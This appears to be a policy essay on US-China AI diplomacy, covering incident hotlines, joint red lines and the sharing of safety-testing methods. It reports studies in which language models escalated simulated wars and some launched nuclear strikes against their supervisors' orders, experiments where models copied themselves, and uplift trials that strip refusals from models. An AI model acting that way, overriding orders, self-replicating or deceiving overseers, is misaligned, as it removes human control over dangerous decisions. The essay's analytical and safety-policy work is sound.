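A threshold based on large-scale danger would have produced almost no warnings in 2026, while one based on escape from control would have produced many. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 published cases of misbehaving agents from OpenAI alone by mid-October. Officials who receive several notices a week about minor events may overlook the one that matters. Neither the escape threshold nor one based on foreign entry would have covered the ship.

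*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) points to a more useful model. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization of an outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: serious impact, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of spread across borders, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. For AI, the last criterion could become whether the other government might mistake the event for a deliberate act. The ship would then qualify easily, and a Medicare-style breach in China would too. The weakened monitoring would not, and the two governments could leave such cases to a periodic summary.

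Open models would remain a problem under any of these tests. Bessent wants each country to report incidents involving "its" models, but anyone can download most Chinese ones and run them privately. If criminals in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, Beijing would probably not know. A workable rule would therefore cover systems that a company or government in the country operates, and treat misuse of published weights separately.

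### What earlier warning lines achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct teletype link. They chose text over speech because it gives the reader time to think and leaves less room for mistranslation. Operators tested the link every hour. Its best-known success came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to help it, not to join the war. A notice about an AI incident should serve much the same purpose by explaining something the other side can see and might misread. The link helped less when one side had something to hide. In December 1979 President Carter used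 it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for the troops.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller and more frequent events. American and Soviet warships had been aiming weapons at each other and occasionally colliding. The agreement banned mock attacks, set out signals for manoeuvres and had naval officers meet every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. The annual meetings helped because officers who shared a practical problem could discuss it in private.

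The closest precedent for accident reporting is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. The convention obliges a government to report "forthwith" any release that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety, and to give its time, place and nature. Its weakness is that the government responsible for the accident is the first to judge whether the release must be reported. In autumn 2017 instruments across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident.

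Other countries can detect a nuclear accident from its fallout. An AI agent leaves traces in a victim's logs, but they may look just like a human hacker's, so the reporting of AI incidents would depend even more on the sender's honesty.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, are the usual model for an AI channel. They exchange formatted messages around the clock, mostly routine notices required by treaties. Al-Sayed sees merit in the format because it would make governments settle technical and organisational questions in advance. The centres have also lasted, and Russia kept sending notices of missile launches after it suspended its participation in New START in 2023. The two governments extended the link to cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used it in 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election.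 That message complained about the other side's conduct, which is much easier for a government to send than an admission of its own failure.

Washington and Beijing have a poor record of communicating in crises. Karson and Koh recount that American calls went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. China also left the defence telephone line unused when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Even in calm periods, a call on that line requires 48 hours' notice. American and Chinese security experts think that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network was an attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards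 for AI risks* (2026). The experts want a dedicated military hotline, which neither government has publicly endorsed. In September, ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported a more general plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

### Why the channel needs little trust

A government can join an incident channel without giving up its models, chips or defences. It decides what to put in each notice and can check any notice it receives against its own evidence. It usually gains little by hiding an accident and has a selfish reason to report one, because it could suffer if the other side mistook the accident for an attack.

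A simple calculation shows how much a notice from a distrusted rival can achieve. Suppose Chinese analysts find an American AI agent in a power company's network and at first see an 80% chance that it is a deliberate attack. They believe that Washington would report a real accident 90% of the time, but would also send a false "accident" notice in 30% of deliberate attacks. If a notice arrives, the chance of an attack becomes

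(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 57%

Other assumptions give these results:

| What the analysts believe | Chance of attack after a notice | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Washington reports 90% of accidents and lies about 30% of attacks | 57% | 97% |
| Companies miss many accidents, so Washington reports only 50% | 71% | 85% |
| Notices include evidence that is hard to fake, so only 5% of attacks come with a false one | 18% | 97% |

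A notice alone leaves the analysts suspicious, and most of the reassurance comes from evidence. Following up with evidence therefore matters more than having a fast hotline, except when commanders have only minutes to respond. The table also shows that once both sides expect warnings, silence looks incriminating, even if a company just failed to notice what its model was doing. So the two governments should agree from the start that a missing notice proves nothing, and let either side use the channel to ask questions.

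False alarms could do harm too. If an American official wrongly warned Beijing that an AI agent was loose in Chinese power networks, operators might shut down healthy equipment. Each notice should state how confident the sender is, and the sender should be able to withdraw it without embarrassment.

Governments will be most reluctant to disclose their own flaws. Let p be the chance that the rival would discover an event and misread it, D the damage if it did, and c the harm to the government from admitting the event. Sending a notice is worthwhile when p × D is greater than c. If D is 100 and c is 5, p has to exceed 5%. A breach of a rival's ministry could meet that threshold, but a near miss inside an American laboratory would not, because China would probably never hear of it. The false report about the ship is in between. The Americans stopped in time, and telling Beijing would have meant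 admitting that a chatbot had nearly sent armed men aboard a Chinese vessel.

Officials could ruin the channel if they tried to use it to establish who was behind an event. Karson and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and use other routes to address clearly hostile acts by a state. But officials often won't know at first whether an event was a hostile act by a state, so they need permission to report it before they are sure.

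### Building a habit of contact

In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis. The argument is that people respond more readily on a line they use every day than on one they have never used. Karson and Koh likewise want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel "warm". *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip Kelly had already made to China in the spring, with two other American researchers, to discuss loss of control. Officials could begin with daily test messages, then compare incidents that companies have already published, which would reveal nothing new, and later rehearse their response to an invented breach.

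*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes a standing body to support the hotline. Through it, the two countries would agree on definitions, share routine information, write the notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a US-China forum on safety at sea. The paper concludes that such forums last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful.

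That precedent also shows that a habit of contact can break when it is needed, because China cancelled the maritime talks, among other contacts, after Pelosi's visit. A civilian host reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Beijing might also demand concessions for taking part. Karson and Koh answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both fear similar accidents, but the burden would be uneven at first. American companies have the most capable models and have published most of the known incidents, so Washington might often be the one reporting an incident.

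Al-Sayed objects that the channel is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies, and that it draws attention away from the developers who caused the failure. She is right that a government can't report what it doesn't know. But "pointless" is too strong, because developers voluntarily disclosed many of the 2026 breaches, and that information would have made useful notices if it had reached Washington within days. A short federal deadline for developers to report incidents would improve the channel more than better equipment would.

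In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that the United States and China have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, EconoTimes reports. Closing those gaps will take negotiation, but officials could name an office on each side and send a first test message within weeks. They should also plan for calls that go unanswered. Companies can publish a short account of any serious incident as soon as it is safe, and Chinese officials can read it even while Beijing refuses American calls.

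## Joint red lines

A red line is a promise about what must never happen. The United States and China have one on paper, about nuclear weapons. They may have a second, about other military decisions, but the only detailed account of it comes from the US Treasury Secretary. Scientists from both countries have proposed much longer lists of red lines. Most of these agreements and proposals leave open how anyone would recognise a breach and what would happen next.

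### What a red line needs

A government can announce a red line in an afternoon. To bind anyone, the line needs four parts:

1. **A prohibited act**, described narrowly enough that both sides would recognise it.
2. **A test** that settles whether the act has happened.
3. **An observer** who can see enough to apply the test.
4. **A consequence** that the violator would want to avoid.

The European Union's AI Act has all four for the uses it bans, such as social scoring (rating people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment). The law defines the practice, and national authorities can investigate a company and fine it up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. No authority stands above the United States and China, so they would have to observe and punish violations themselves.

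The consequence for crossing a red line is the easiest part to get wrong. In August 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. A year later, an attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used. Obama threatened air strikes but never ordered them. The threat still led Syria to give up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under a deal between the United States and Russia, but Syria later used chemical weapons again.

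Red lines also differ in what they restrict. A line on use covers what people do with AI, such as letting software launch a weapon, and a government can order its own forces to respect it. A line on system behaviour covers what the AI itself does, such as copying itself to other computers or deceiving the people who oversee it. A government can't simply order a model to obey, so a breach of its own promise may surprise it. A line on development covers what companies build, such as a system that designs its own successor. It applies before the danger exists, but a country that wants to lead in AI would give up the most by accepting it.

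The right consequence for crossing a red line depends on whether the breach was deliberate. A government that hands launch authority to software has broken its word, but one whose company loses control of an AI agent may just have had an accident. If the two governments punished accidents as harshly as deliberate breaches, both would have a reason to hide accidents. For red lines on how AI systems behave, it would make more sense to require a prompt warning and a repair, and to penalise only concealment.

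### The nuclear statement of 2024

After President Biden and President Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments recorded the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in their accounts of the meeting. This was already American policy, as the Pentagon had promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China had made no comparable public commitment before, so the statement mattered mostly because it added one from China.

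It covers only the final decision. An AI system could still detect a supposed attack, estimate how likely it was to be real, draw up the options and recommend one to a president who had a few minutes to approve it. The two governments did not define "control" or agree on how to verify it.

A false alarm in 1983 suggests what human control would have to mean in practice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles that September. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and, against procedure, reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, ask whether a military AI system would leave room for that kind of disobedience. Petrov could refuse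 because he had some time, some reason to doubt the machine and a decision that was really his. An officer who sees only what the software shows and has thirty seconds to confirm has none of these, even though a human is still formally in control.

Chinese experts have suggested building on the statement. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He would rather the two countries agree on red lines within those systems, with detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. He would also bring in Britain, France and Russia. Cai Cuihong also thinks the talks should cover red lines in nuclear command. These proposals address the right gap. The two militaries could, for example, agree never to base a launch decision on a warning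 that only an AI system has assessed.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The second agreement is harder to pin down. Bessent gave more than one version of it in his remarks on CNBC, which AsiaOne reported:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

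Taken literally, a rule about "any" military decision could cover the automatic guns on American warships, which can fire at incoming missiles faster than sailors could decide to, and similar guns on Chinese ships. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every shot. Trump and Xi therefore more likely discussed the narrower rule about "major" actions. But Bessent did not define "major", and a swarm of small drones could start a war just as a large missile strike could.

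The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but its wording is weaker, since people can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it. People were involved throughout the spring incident with the Chinese ship, and they still came close to boarding it because of a false AI-assisted report. A closer look stopped them, but nothing in Bessent's account would have required one.

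Bessent runs the Treasury, not the armed forces, so an order from the Pentagon would be better evidence that the agreement has changed anything. He did say that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's account, but it has not publicly denied it. Xinhua's official report of the meeting includes only Xi's general call for AI to remain under human control, which is a standing Chinese formula. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had used it at the White House in September. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated it in October when he called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". The formula is compatible with Bessent's account but too general to confirm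 it.

The reverse had happened after the September summit. Wang announced that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The AI passages of the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contain no such promise. So each government has reported an understanding that the other's published account leaves out.

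Trump did not define "minimum guardrails", a phrase that comes from an interview he gave to NBC, according to BigGo Finance. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's report of the meeting or in the two governments' September texts on AI. It is therefore best read as the president's summary of a conversation, not the name of an agreement.

### What scientists have proposed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track 2 meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants published a list of five red lines. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist.

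- **Replication and improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
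- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Most of these red lines forbid an ability, which is stricter than forbidding an act. The difference mattered later that year, when researchers at Fudan University gave two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. The Meta model succeeded in half of its attempts and the Alibaba model in nine out of ten. The researchers announced that AI had passed the red line on self-replication. A sceptic could answer that the models had human approval, since the researchers had told them to do it. Both readings are defensible. The scientists who drew up the red lines had created no body to choose between them, and no government treated the result as a breach.

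To enforce the red lines, the Beijing signatories wanted governments to register the most advanced models and developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines. At a later meeting in Venice in September 2024, participants called for international emergency planning and research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for verifiable red lines based on both what a system can do and what it tends to do, and for an international body to standardise the tests. Considering both capability and tendency would partly settle the Fudan dispute, because a model that can copy itself only when told to is less alarming than one that does so unprompted.

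Developers have also proposed red lines. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a risk framework with red lines that a model must not cross and lower "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Governments would do well to copy the yellow lines, because a rule that applies only at the point of disaster is too late to help.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines drew a wider group of signatories. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and over 70 organisations signed at the launch. The individuals included Hinton, Bengio and Yao, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, former heads of state such as Mary Robinson of Ireland, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories asked governments to agree by the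 end of 2026 on operational and strongly enforced red lines.

The organisers gave examples of red lines, but the signatories did not commit themselves to a fixed list. Some examples concerned uses of AI, such as control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the impersonation of people. Others concerned help with weapons of mass destruction, harmful cyber operations, systems that replicate or improve themselves without permission, and systems that people cannot shut down. Leaving the list open probably made it easier to collect signatures. It also postponed the hardest arguments, since Washington and Beijing both invest heavily in military autonomy and surveillance. The deadline is now less than four weeks away, and the two governments are far from such an agreement.

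### Three lines put to the test

| | Nuclear launch | Help with biological weapons | Autonomous self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited act** | An AI system launches a nuclear weapon without a human decision | A developer releases a model that greatly helps an untrained person make a biological weapon | An AI system builds a more capable successor without human approval |
| **Test** | Whether an authorised person gave the order, with a real chance to refuse | A trial comparing people who have the model with people who don't | None that both sides accept |
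| **Observer** | The country's own officers; no outsider before a launch | Anyone, if the weights are public; otherwise the developer and perhaps its government | The developer's own staff |
| **Consequence** | None stated | None between governments | None |
| **Kind of line** | Use | Development and release | Behaviour and development |

The red line against automated nuclear launch is the clearest prohibition, but a rival cannot observe a breach in time. A missile in flight looks the same whether a person or a program launched it, and the victim would retaliate either way. The penalty therefore has to follow from something earlier, such as evidence that a government has tested an automatic launch system. Even then, the other side would be relying on spies or defectors for that evidence.

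The biological red line comes closest to passing. Testers can recruit people with no laboratory training, give half of them access to the model, and compare how far each group gets with harmless versions of the relevant tasks. American and Chinese experts would still have to agree on how large a difference counts as substantial help. Each country's experts could run the trial themselves on the other country's open-weight models. But nobody can recall weights once they are published, so the test needs to come before release. Each government could agree to block or delay any model that failed, and to treat the other's failure to do so as grounds for restricting the developer's products.

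Autonomous self-improvement is the most dangerous of these acts on many accounts of AI risk, and the red line against it is the weakest. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. If an agent proposed a thousand changes to a training program and a manager approved them all without reading them, the Beijing wording might permit it, because a human approved the result. A usable rule would have to require something more concrete, such as a written decision by a named person before each training run above a certain size. That would turn a red line on behaviour into a limit on development, and a rival could check compliance only by inspecting data centres.

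### Is a line worth having if nobody can check it?

The earlier formula for detection delays implies that if the other side can never detect a breach, the promise holds only if breaking it brings no advantage (T is no greater than R).

Nuclear launch probably meets that condition, because leaders rarely want to hand their most important decision to a machine. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s to order a retaliatory strike if the leadership was dead, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. But Fujimoto and Benz argue that an AI arms race would push commanders to replace people with faster and cheaper systems, until human oversight became impractical. Self-improvement falls far short of the condition, because a developer that automated its research in secret might gain a decisive lead.

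Supporters of unverifiable red lines can reply that a promise can shape doctrine as well as payoffs, because officers write plans, buy equipment and train people to fit declared policy. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles, consistent with this pledge. But the Soviet Union made the same pledge in 1982, and Warsaw Pact documents that came to light after the Cold War included plans to use nuclear weapons early in a European war. In both cases, military preparations were a better guide to the government's intentions than the pledge itself.

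A public promise also gives people at home a standard to hold their government to. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union and its allies accepted human rights principles that nobody could enforce. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague soon formed groups that cited the text against their governments. The groups were influential in the long run, though many members went to prison and the Moscow group had to disband in 1982. An AI red line would work better as such a standard in the United States, where members of Congress could question generals about it, than in China.

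Critics call such promises cheap talk, a game theory term for messages that the sender gives up nothing to send. Suppose American officials see a 50% chance that China will respect a line. If China would certainly sign when it meant to respect the line, and would sign 90% of the time when it meant to break it, its signature should raise their estimate only to 53%. Signals that required China to give something up would be stronger evidence. For example, China could publish the orders it had given its armed forces and let foreign officers watch an exercise. If it would certainly do this when it meant to comply, but only 30% of the time when it meant to cheat, the estimate would rise to 77%. That is still below the 86% needed in the earlier stag hunt in which being left behind was a disaster.

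The more serious objection is that a red line may give false security to the side that trusts it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding its own biological weapons programme. How much this matters depends on what the complying side gives up. If China secretly let software launch nuclear weapons, the United States would lose nothing by having kept its own launches under human control, as long as it had kept planning for that possibility. But if American companies stopped automating their research because of a Chinese promise that nobody could verify, they might lose their lead before anyone noticed that China had broken it. Governments should therefore accept an unverifiable red line when they would want to follow it regardless, and refuse one that is safe only if the rival complies.

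Human control over major military decisions is a mostly acceptable red line. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might also insist that its adversary keep humans in charge, even without trusting those humans, because a fully autonomous force could be worse.

### Is it too early?

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that AI arms control is possible yet, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. They point to confidence-building measures as an alternative. They also see no way to verify whether a model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. In one study they cite, researchers put five language models in charge of simulated countries, and all five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In another, with twelve later models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders. Those models are now well out of date, and their behavior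 in a simulation may differ from their behavior in a real war, but no reliable test has replaced such experiments.

This is a strong argument against a red line on how military models behave, because a promise that a model won't escalate is empty if nobody can test it. It is a weaker argument against a red line on how they are used, since it is sensible to leave decisions to humans when a machine's judgment cannot be checked. Fujimoto and Benz likewise consider human oversight critical until countries can agree on which capabilities to prohibit.

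Some scholars object that arms control exposes weaknesses to an enemy, can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power, or is futile while the underlying interests conflict. The first two objections apply mainly to inspections and limits on weapons, and a statement about who makes decisions involves neither. The third is stronger because a red line would not settle the dispute over Taiwan, though it might still keep a software error from starting a war over the island.

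Waiting also carries risks, because armed forces that have built their plans around autonomous weapons will resist giving them up, much as both superpowers held on to multiple warheads after SALT I. Fujimoto and Benz argue that discussing definitions now could discourage countries from rushing to build weapons that nobody could verify later.

At their December meeting in Miami, Trump and Xi could publish one sentence on military decisions, identical in English and Chinese, and ask their defence ministries to define "major" and "involved" within six months. If Beijing declined to sign even that, Washington would at least know that the two countries had not reached the agreement Bessent described.

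## Sharing safety methods without sharing capabilities

Any red line on what a model can do depends on a good test, and each country would benefit if the other's developers tested better. But some safety research also makes models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also helped turn erratic text predictors into commercial chatbots. Governments that want to exchange safety methods therefore have to work out which ones they can share without making the other country's models much more capable.

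In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, both countries gained from preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the systems they protect.

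### Four risks in four areas

Their 2025 paper asks four questions about any joint project on AI safety:

- Would it advance the most capable AI systems in general, including their dangerous abilities?
- Would it help the rival catch up?
- Would it expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid?
- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

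The paper then applies these questions to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Suitable for rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | Visitors learn about chips and site security, or hide a flaw in the checking tool | More suitable |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standard to favour their own companies | More suitable |
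| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety experiments | The rival uses them for other work, or tampers with them | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can attack a network | Testers reveal how to get the most out of a model, or what they know about weapons | Harder |

Verification carries little risk of sharing capabilities because it can be limited to confirming a claim both sides already know, such as the size of a training run. Protocols are also low-risk because they mostly contain what experts in both countries already know. Evaluations are riskier to share because a good tester tries to find the most a model can do, and the techniques for doing so can also make the model more useful. For example, telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tests, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A difficult test also gives a developer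 who wants a dangerous model a way to measure progress.

The differences within each area seem at least as important as the differences between areas. A test for biased answers is an evaluation but reveals nothing sensitive, while some mathematical verification methods could uncover abilities that a model's own developer had missed. Governments would do better to judge each project separately than to approve or forbid a whole field. The paper also leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so it can't be used to identify the best projects. A shared glossary, for example, is very safe but would prevent few disasters by itself.

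### A common test for help with biological weapons

Tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons are valuable but hard to share, because much of the knowledge behind them is secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help with such weapons. Other developers are close to releasing similarly capable models with open weights.

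The trial suggested earlier for a biological red line, which compares novices who have a model with novices who don't, is called an uplift study. If American and Chinese experts wanted a common protocol for one, they would have to add some details:

1. The experts agree on the kind of attacker they are worried about, which determines whom the testers recruit.
2. Testers in each country choose the harmless tasks and assign volunteers to the two groups at random.
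3. Both groups can use the internet, so that the trial measures only what the model adds. The testers turn off the model's refusals, since a criminal might get around them, and retrain an open model to be as harmful as they can make it.
4. Graders score the work without knowing who had the model.
5. The testers compare the difference between the groups with a threshold that both governments set in advance.

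The two governments could divide the information in three:

| Publish | Exchange privately | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of attacker, the design of the trial, the scoring rules and the threshold | Results for models already on the market, margins of error, and mistakes made in running the trial | The weapons knowledge behind the tasks, the tasks themselves, the best prompts and tools, ways around safeguards, and results for unreleased models |

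UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian AI safety institute's principle of "selective disclosure", under which evaluators explain their purpose and method but withhold dangerous data. Withholding the test tasks also helps keep the test valid, because developers might otherwise train a model on them, deliberately or by accident.

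If the tasks are secret, Beijing can't tell whether the Americans chose ones on which any model would look harmless. Before the trial, each side could send the other a hash of its task file, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. If a side later had to show its tasks to an agreed referee, the referee could use the hash to check that they hadn't been changed. The hash wouldn't prove that the tasks were any good. A better check would be for both countries to test the same open-weight model. If the Americans found that it helped novices a great deal and the Chinese found that it didn't, at least one trial would probably be faulty, and the experts could look for the fault without discussing a secret model.

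Testing the same model would also let countries pool their results and detect smaller effects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Those models are now old, and a trial of that size can miss sizeable effects. If 5% of volunteers could complete the tasks without AI, a trial with 75 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20% with AI. Detecting a rise to 10% would take about 430 people in each group. If two countries ran identical trials of the original size and pooled the results, they could detect a rise to about 15%.

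Each government would learn how the other runs its trials, how much help from a model it considers intolerable and whether its testers are competent, but not how to make a weapon or train a better model. Results for unreleased models would be withheld, because if Washington told Beijing that an American model had failed, Beijing would also learn which model was worth stealing. Without those results, however, neither government could tell whether the other had acted on a failure before release.

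The exchange would also be uneven, because Chinese testers can't download the leading American models. Bengio and colleagues describe a possible remedy, a "double-blind" system that hides the model's weights from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. They consider such systems technically possible, but engineers still have to build them and integrate them with existing systems. Rivals would also have to agree on who operates them.

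### What scientists and institutes have done

Publication is the easiest form of exchange. It needs no agreement, and a rival can adopt a published method without admitting its source. In parallel testing, the countries run the same protocol on their own machines and compare results. Joint exercises may require testers to have access to each other's systems or models. Bucknall and colleagues call parallel work "coordination" and joint work "collaboration". For rivals, parallel testing seems the best compromise, since it shows whether the two countries' methods agree without giving either access to the other's computers.

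American and Chinese researchers already work together a good deal. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most of the Americans' papers have no foreign co-author. In April 2025, scientists from several countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information, and calls subjects suited to this kind of sharing "areas of mutual interest".

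The second meeting, in May 2026, led to a longer report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. A think tank under China's industry ministry also contributed, but the list includes no US government body. The contributors did not commit their employers to anything, so the report is better evidence of scientific agreement than of what companies or governments will do.

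The 2026 report includes risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest, while Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. These positions are compatible because Bengio and colleagues make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and their first example is a shared risk threshold, which can be published without the test behind it. The two documents agree on verification and standards, but that agreement is weaker evidence because Bengio, Bucknall and Sören Mindermann worked on both.

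National institutes have gone as far as testing models together, but without China. Their network, founded in 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. An early exercise tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages, as described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). South Korea and Singapore have also run their own test of whether AI agents could complete everyday office and customer-service tasks without leaking private data, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

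The network's third exercise is the most useful example for rivals. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how Singapore led tests for fraud and data leakage while Britain led those for cybersecurity. For the fraud and leakage tests, the institutes took most of their tasks from public datasets and translated them from English into eight languages, including Mandarin. Singapore ran these tests on two models, which the report does not name. The models used simulated tools, so an agent that agreed to commit fraud couldn't defraud anyone. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people checked the verdicts. The aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank the models.

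Public tasks, unnamed models and simulated tools would all suit a test with China, but the exercise shows only that friendly governments can run such a test. Even the United States, a network member, was not listed as a participant. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes a more limited American role. Its AI centre hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025 and promised to keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in it. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul as they completed their first best-practice guidance, which covers how to choose tests, get the best performance from a model and make results comparable. Chinese testers could follow published guidance without joining the network.

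So far, the only sign that the two governments will share methods for pre-release testing is Bessent's remark in November, reported by The Straits Times, that they "expect to exchange" best practices. AsiaOne's account of his comments after the Shenzhen meeting includes nothing about testing. By early December, neither government had announced that an exchange had taken place. They may also mean different things by a pre-release test, since China designed its compulsory assessments largely to control content. An exchange should therefore begin by identifying the specific danger each test is meant to find.

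### Leaks, spies and indifferent developers

Testers could reveal too much. An American tester explaining why a test failed might describe the prompt that finally made the model succeed, and a Chinese developer could use it immediately. Safeguards can also contain dangerous information. For example, Bengio and colleagues want developers to share filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data, but a detailed filter also shows which material is useful for weapons. Governments could publish the general design without sharing the detailed lists.

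Delegates could also use the talks to gather intelligence. If American experts asked repeatedly about one kind of cyberattack, their Chinese counterparts might infer that an American model had just learned to carry it out. The two sides could reduce this risk by agreeing on topics in advance and discussing only public models. For shared software, Bucknall and colleagues suggest open development with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. That makes a backdoor harder to hide, though a skilled intelligence agency might still manage it.

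Better safety methods would help Chinese companies sell their models, which would hurt American competitors, but Americans would also suffer if a Chinese open model helped someone start an epidemic. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest working together on safeguards for open models, a technical problem that nobody has solved. This is a good subject for exchange because the United States would gain from safer Chinese models without asking China to stop publishing them.

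A more serious limitation is that developers may not use the methods they already have. Bengio and colleagues conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Sharing better methods would not help much if a developer skipped its tests to release a model sooner.

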